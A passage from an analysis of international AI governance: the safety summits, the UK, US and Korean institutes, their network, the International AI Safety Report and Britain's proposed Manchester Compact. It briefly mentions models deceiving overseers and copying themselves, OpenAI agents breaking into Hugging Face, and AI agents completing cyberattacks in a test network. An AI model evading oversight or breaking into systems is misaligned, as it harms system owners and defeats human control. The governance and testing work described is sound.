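The Seoul texts are the most specific of the series. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), which includes the ministers' statement, describes a model as posing a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could deceive its overseers or copy itself without permission. The ministers cited the chemical and biological weapons conventions and Security Council resolution 1540, and planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit.

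China signed neither Seoul text, for unclear reasons. But a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they measure their models' risks, including misuse, and which risks they would consider intolerable.

Governments did not agree on thresholds in Paris. The statement there was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States and Britain, which had done the most to start institutes, refused to sign it. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The British government, by contrast, wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security.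 Some critics suspected that it mainly wanted to please the US government, but its stated reason was consistent with its decision three days later to put the word "security" in its own institute's name.

The United States did sign the declaration in New Delhi, a day after the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Signing was easy to reconcile with that position. The text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times but not the words "risk", "harm", "misuse" or "safety".

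*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that more than 100 countries sent representatives to New Delhi, so some of them did not endorse the declaration. The embassy's list of 89 endorsers omits Nigeria and Türkiye, which were both at Bletchley. They may have endorsed it later, since Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91.

### Was the wider agenda a mistake?

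Bletchley was a closed event about risks. India's summit admitted 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and a senior Indian official called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. Many of the countries that joined in 2026 have no frontier laboratory and little influence over one. A summit on how American companies test their models gives them little to do, and they later told the UN's Dialogue in Geneva that they worry more about missing AI's benefits. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many hoped the meeting would help middle powers prevent the gains from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies.

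The result drew criticism both from people worried about catastrophe and from people worried about harms already happening. The first group wanted the old focus back, and Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* predicted that such a broad agenda would make concrete results unlikely. In the second group, Amnesty International objected that voluntary pledges do nothing to stop predictive policing or biometric surveillance, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes complaints of corporate capture and of campaigners physically shut out. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

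The second group had been unhappy at Bletchley too. The AI Now Institute (2026) writes that the summit's emphasis on future existential risks provoked heated debate about the harms people were already suffering. The change of subject in Paris and New Delhi could have been an improvement for them if governments had replaced the warnings with firm commitments on surveillance or welfare.

Safety and opportunity also conflict less than the summits made it seem. The Atlantic Council's Trisha Ray points out that a confident but wrong forecast could harm a small farmer more than a tentative but correct one. Such a farmer needs tested AI as much as a bank does. The governments in New Delhi could have repeated Seoul's sentence on biological weapons without weakening their plans for agriculture. Five months after the New Delhi summit, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of event the Seoul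 ministers had in mind when they wrote about models that evade oversight.

### Three institutes

#### The United Kingdom

In spring 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models. A week before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. Ministers told Parliament that the institute was the first of its kind in the world, and that it would test models and research their safety with other countries.

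The institute's staff check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how easily users can get round its safeguards, and whether it might escape human control. They depend on companies for early access to models and cannot stop a company from releasing one.

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. It still studies loss of control over AI, which has since become its most prominent subject.

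#### The United States

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI directing NIST, the institute's parent agency, to write guidelines for testing models. The summit therefore explains the timing of the announcement better than the policy itself.

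In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute examine their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center now concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses. The administration also told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which fits poorly with testing those companies' products. Still, the center kept its agreements with the laboratories, and in 2026 it was one of the two agencies they told about their encryption discoveries.

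#### South Korea

South Korea is the clearest case of a summit leading to an institute. President Yoon Suk-yeol announced plans for the institute while chairing the Seoul meeting, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*, and it opened that November inside a state research centre for electronics. It evaluates risks such as misuse and loss of control, and has taken part in international tests of AI agents. The institute continued after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute and keeps "safety" in the institute's name.

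#### Did the summits cause them?

All three governments might have started testing models anyway, because ChatGPT had alarmed or excited countries around the world that year. But they could have given the job to existing regulators or made testing compulsory, instead of all choosing the same kind of body. Japan, Singapore, Canada and France also created or designated institutes within about fifteen months of the Bletchley summit. Most had similar names and no powers over companies, which suggests copying. As with the OECD's definition of AI, the international process seems to have influenced the form of national policy more than the decision to have one.

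### The institutes' network

In Seoul, ten governments and the EU agreed to connect their institutes in a network. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) treated this plan as one of the main outcomes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

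Members test the same models together and compare methods. They have run tests in several languages, including Korean and Swahili, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. This work is useful because, if two institutes get different results from the same model, a government should know that before it bases a rule on either result.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name avoids the word "safety", which had become politically awkward in Washington, and the United States remained a member. The network has no authority over companies or its own members, and China, where most of the leading open-weight models are developed, was not a founding member. So the network's common methods may not be applied to those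 models unless a member downloads and tests them.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also asked for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* describes the UN's climate panel as the inspiration for the report. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition came out before the Paris summit. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

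More than 100 independent experts contributed to the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplies the secretariat. The United States backed the previous edition but not this one.

The experts' main findings on misuse were:

- **Crime.** Criminals were using AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who had not consented. Good data on how often this happens were scarce.
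- **Manipulation.** AI-written text changed people's beliefs about as well as human-written text in experiments, but there was little evidence of widespread use for manipulation in the real world.
- **Cyberattacks.** An AI agent in one competition found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations, and the experts could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
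- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Developers had strengthened the safeguards on some general-purpose models, but only 3 per cent of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any.

The biological finding complicates a policy aimed only at frontier models, because university laboratories as well as large companies make specialised tools, and many are free to download. The cyber finding has gone out of date faster. In February the experts judged that AI could not yet carry out whole attacks reliably without people. By December, two OpenAI models had done so against the British institute's hardest simulated network, though nobody was defending it. A yearly report is too infrequent to track such changes, and in late 2025 the experts began publishing shorter updates between editions.

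### The Manchester Compact

The British institute's warnings became public on 30 November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), said they were highly uncertain but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also found that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

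Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee that day. The transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, also has him telling members that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He then proposed that the G20, whose presidency Britain holds in 2027, agree on a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, lists four "guardrails":

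- AI does what people want, and they can detect problems and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The last of these is about dual use in the broad sense and is the hardest to carry out. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors, which is impossible once they publish the weights. China and France, both G20 members, praised open models in Geneva.

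Independent checking is more promising. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories, where they would see more than a questionnaire can show. He also offered his institute's help to other countries, which would benefit governments that have no testers. But Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. If inspectors could see everything but publish little, their work would reassure the company's own government more than other governments.

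G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported in September that Britain wants to act as an honest broker. That will take skill because the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and normally works by consensus. Under the American presidency, the G20 has emphasised growth. The G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a text from September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and a "new era of industry". Burnham was careful to describe "guardrails" as President Trump's own word.

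#### International principles before a British law

When the committee asked Burnham about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the government has no timetable for a bill. In its 2024 manifesto, Burnham's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

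One reasonable argument for waiting is that AI companies operate across borders, so a British law that differed from other countries' laws could add costs without making a model trained in California any safer. Agreed principles would also give Parliament something to copy, as the OECD did for the EU when it was drafting the AI Act.

The argument against is stronger for at least some rules. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) called for immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, because existing laws are patchy and let large developers pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. It is also passing a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill is useful, but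 Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully cover the wider problems of AI.

Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government trying to lead abroad while struggling to agree on how far rules should go at home. Without waiting for the G20, Britain could require developers to report incidents and to give its institute access to their models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so such a law would apply directly to at least one frontier laboratory. Other governments might also take the Manchester Compact more seriously if its host had already adopted part of it. Burnham accepted that governments may need to start on safeguards before the summit.

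### Small summits and universal forums

Governments have said less about danger in summit statements as the number of signatories has grown. Eleven signatories in Seoul agreed to link their institutes, while 89 in New Delhi could not agree to include the word "risk" in their statement. The number of signatories is only part of the explanation. The 28 countries at Bletchley included China and still agreed on a warning about catastrophe. The biggest change since then has been in the position of the US government, which wanted safety institutes in 2023 and attacked talk of safety in 2025. Even a summit of ten countries would struggle to agree if one of them had most of the leading laboratories and its government objected.

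Small groups are better at technical work. Testers can share a dataset without first agreeing on what human rights require, and any member can leave without blocking the rest. Government institutes can consult their own intelligence services about hostile states, whereas the UN's scientific panel is not allowed to study military AI. But a small group has little legitimacy with the countries it leaves out. Those countries will use the same models and suffer from the same attacks, and they may see a threshold chosen by eleven rich or well-connected governments as another export control.

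The two kinds of forum could divide the work. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) proposed that the UN's Dialogue add measurable indicators and accountability to New Delhi's principles, but the Dialogue that July did not. A more modest plan might work better, in which the institutes develop tests and the UN helps other countries use them. Burnham's offer of British expertise would fit that plan whether or not the G20 agrees on anything. The next AI summit is also due in Geneva, in 2027.

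### The four questions

1. **What did the forum produce?** The summits produced declarations, voluntary commitments by companies, and a scientific report. They also started a network of institutes that still operates.
2. **Whom does it bind?** Nobody. The companies' commitments in Seoul were voluntary too, although some laws now require similar things. Since 2026, for example, California has made large frontier developers publish safety frameworks.
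3. **Which national law or institution can be traced to it?** South Korea's institute can, since its president announced it at the summit he was hosting. The British and American institutes owe the summits part of their timing. California's law resembles the Seoul commitments, but several companies had published such frameworks before Seoul, so legislators may simply have followed the industry.
4. **Would the state have acted anyway?** Britain already had. The United States would probably have tested models through NIST, perhaps without a separate institute. South Korea might have acted later. On legislation, the influence may even run the wrong way, because Britain is now citing an agreement that does not yet exist as a reason to put off its own AI bill.
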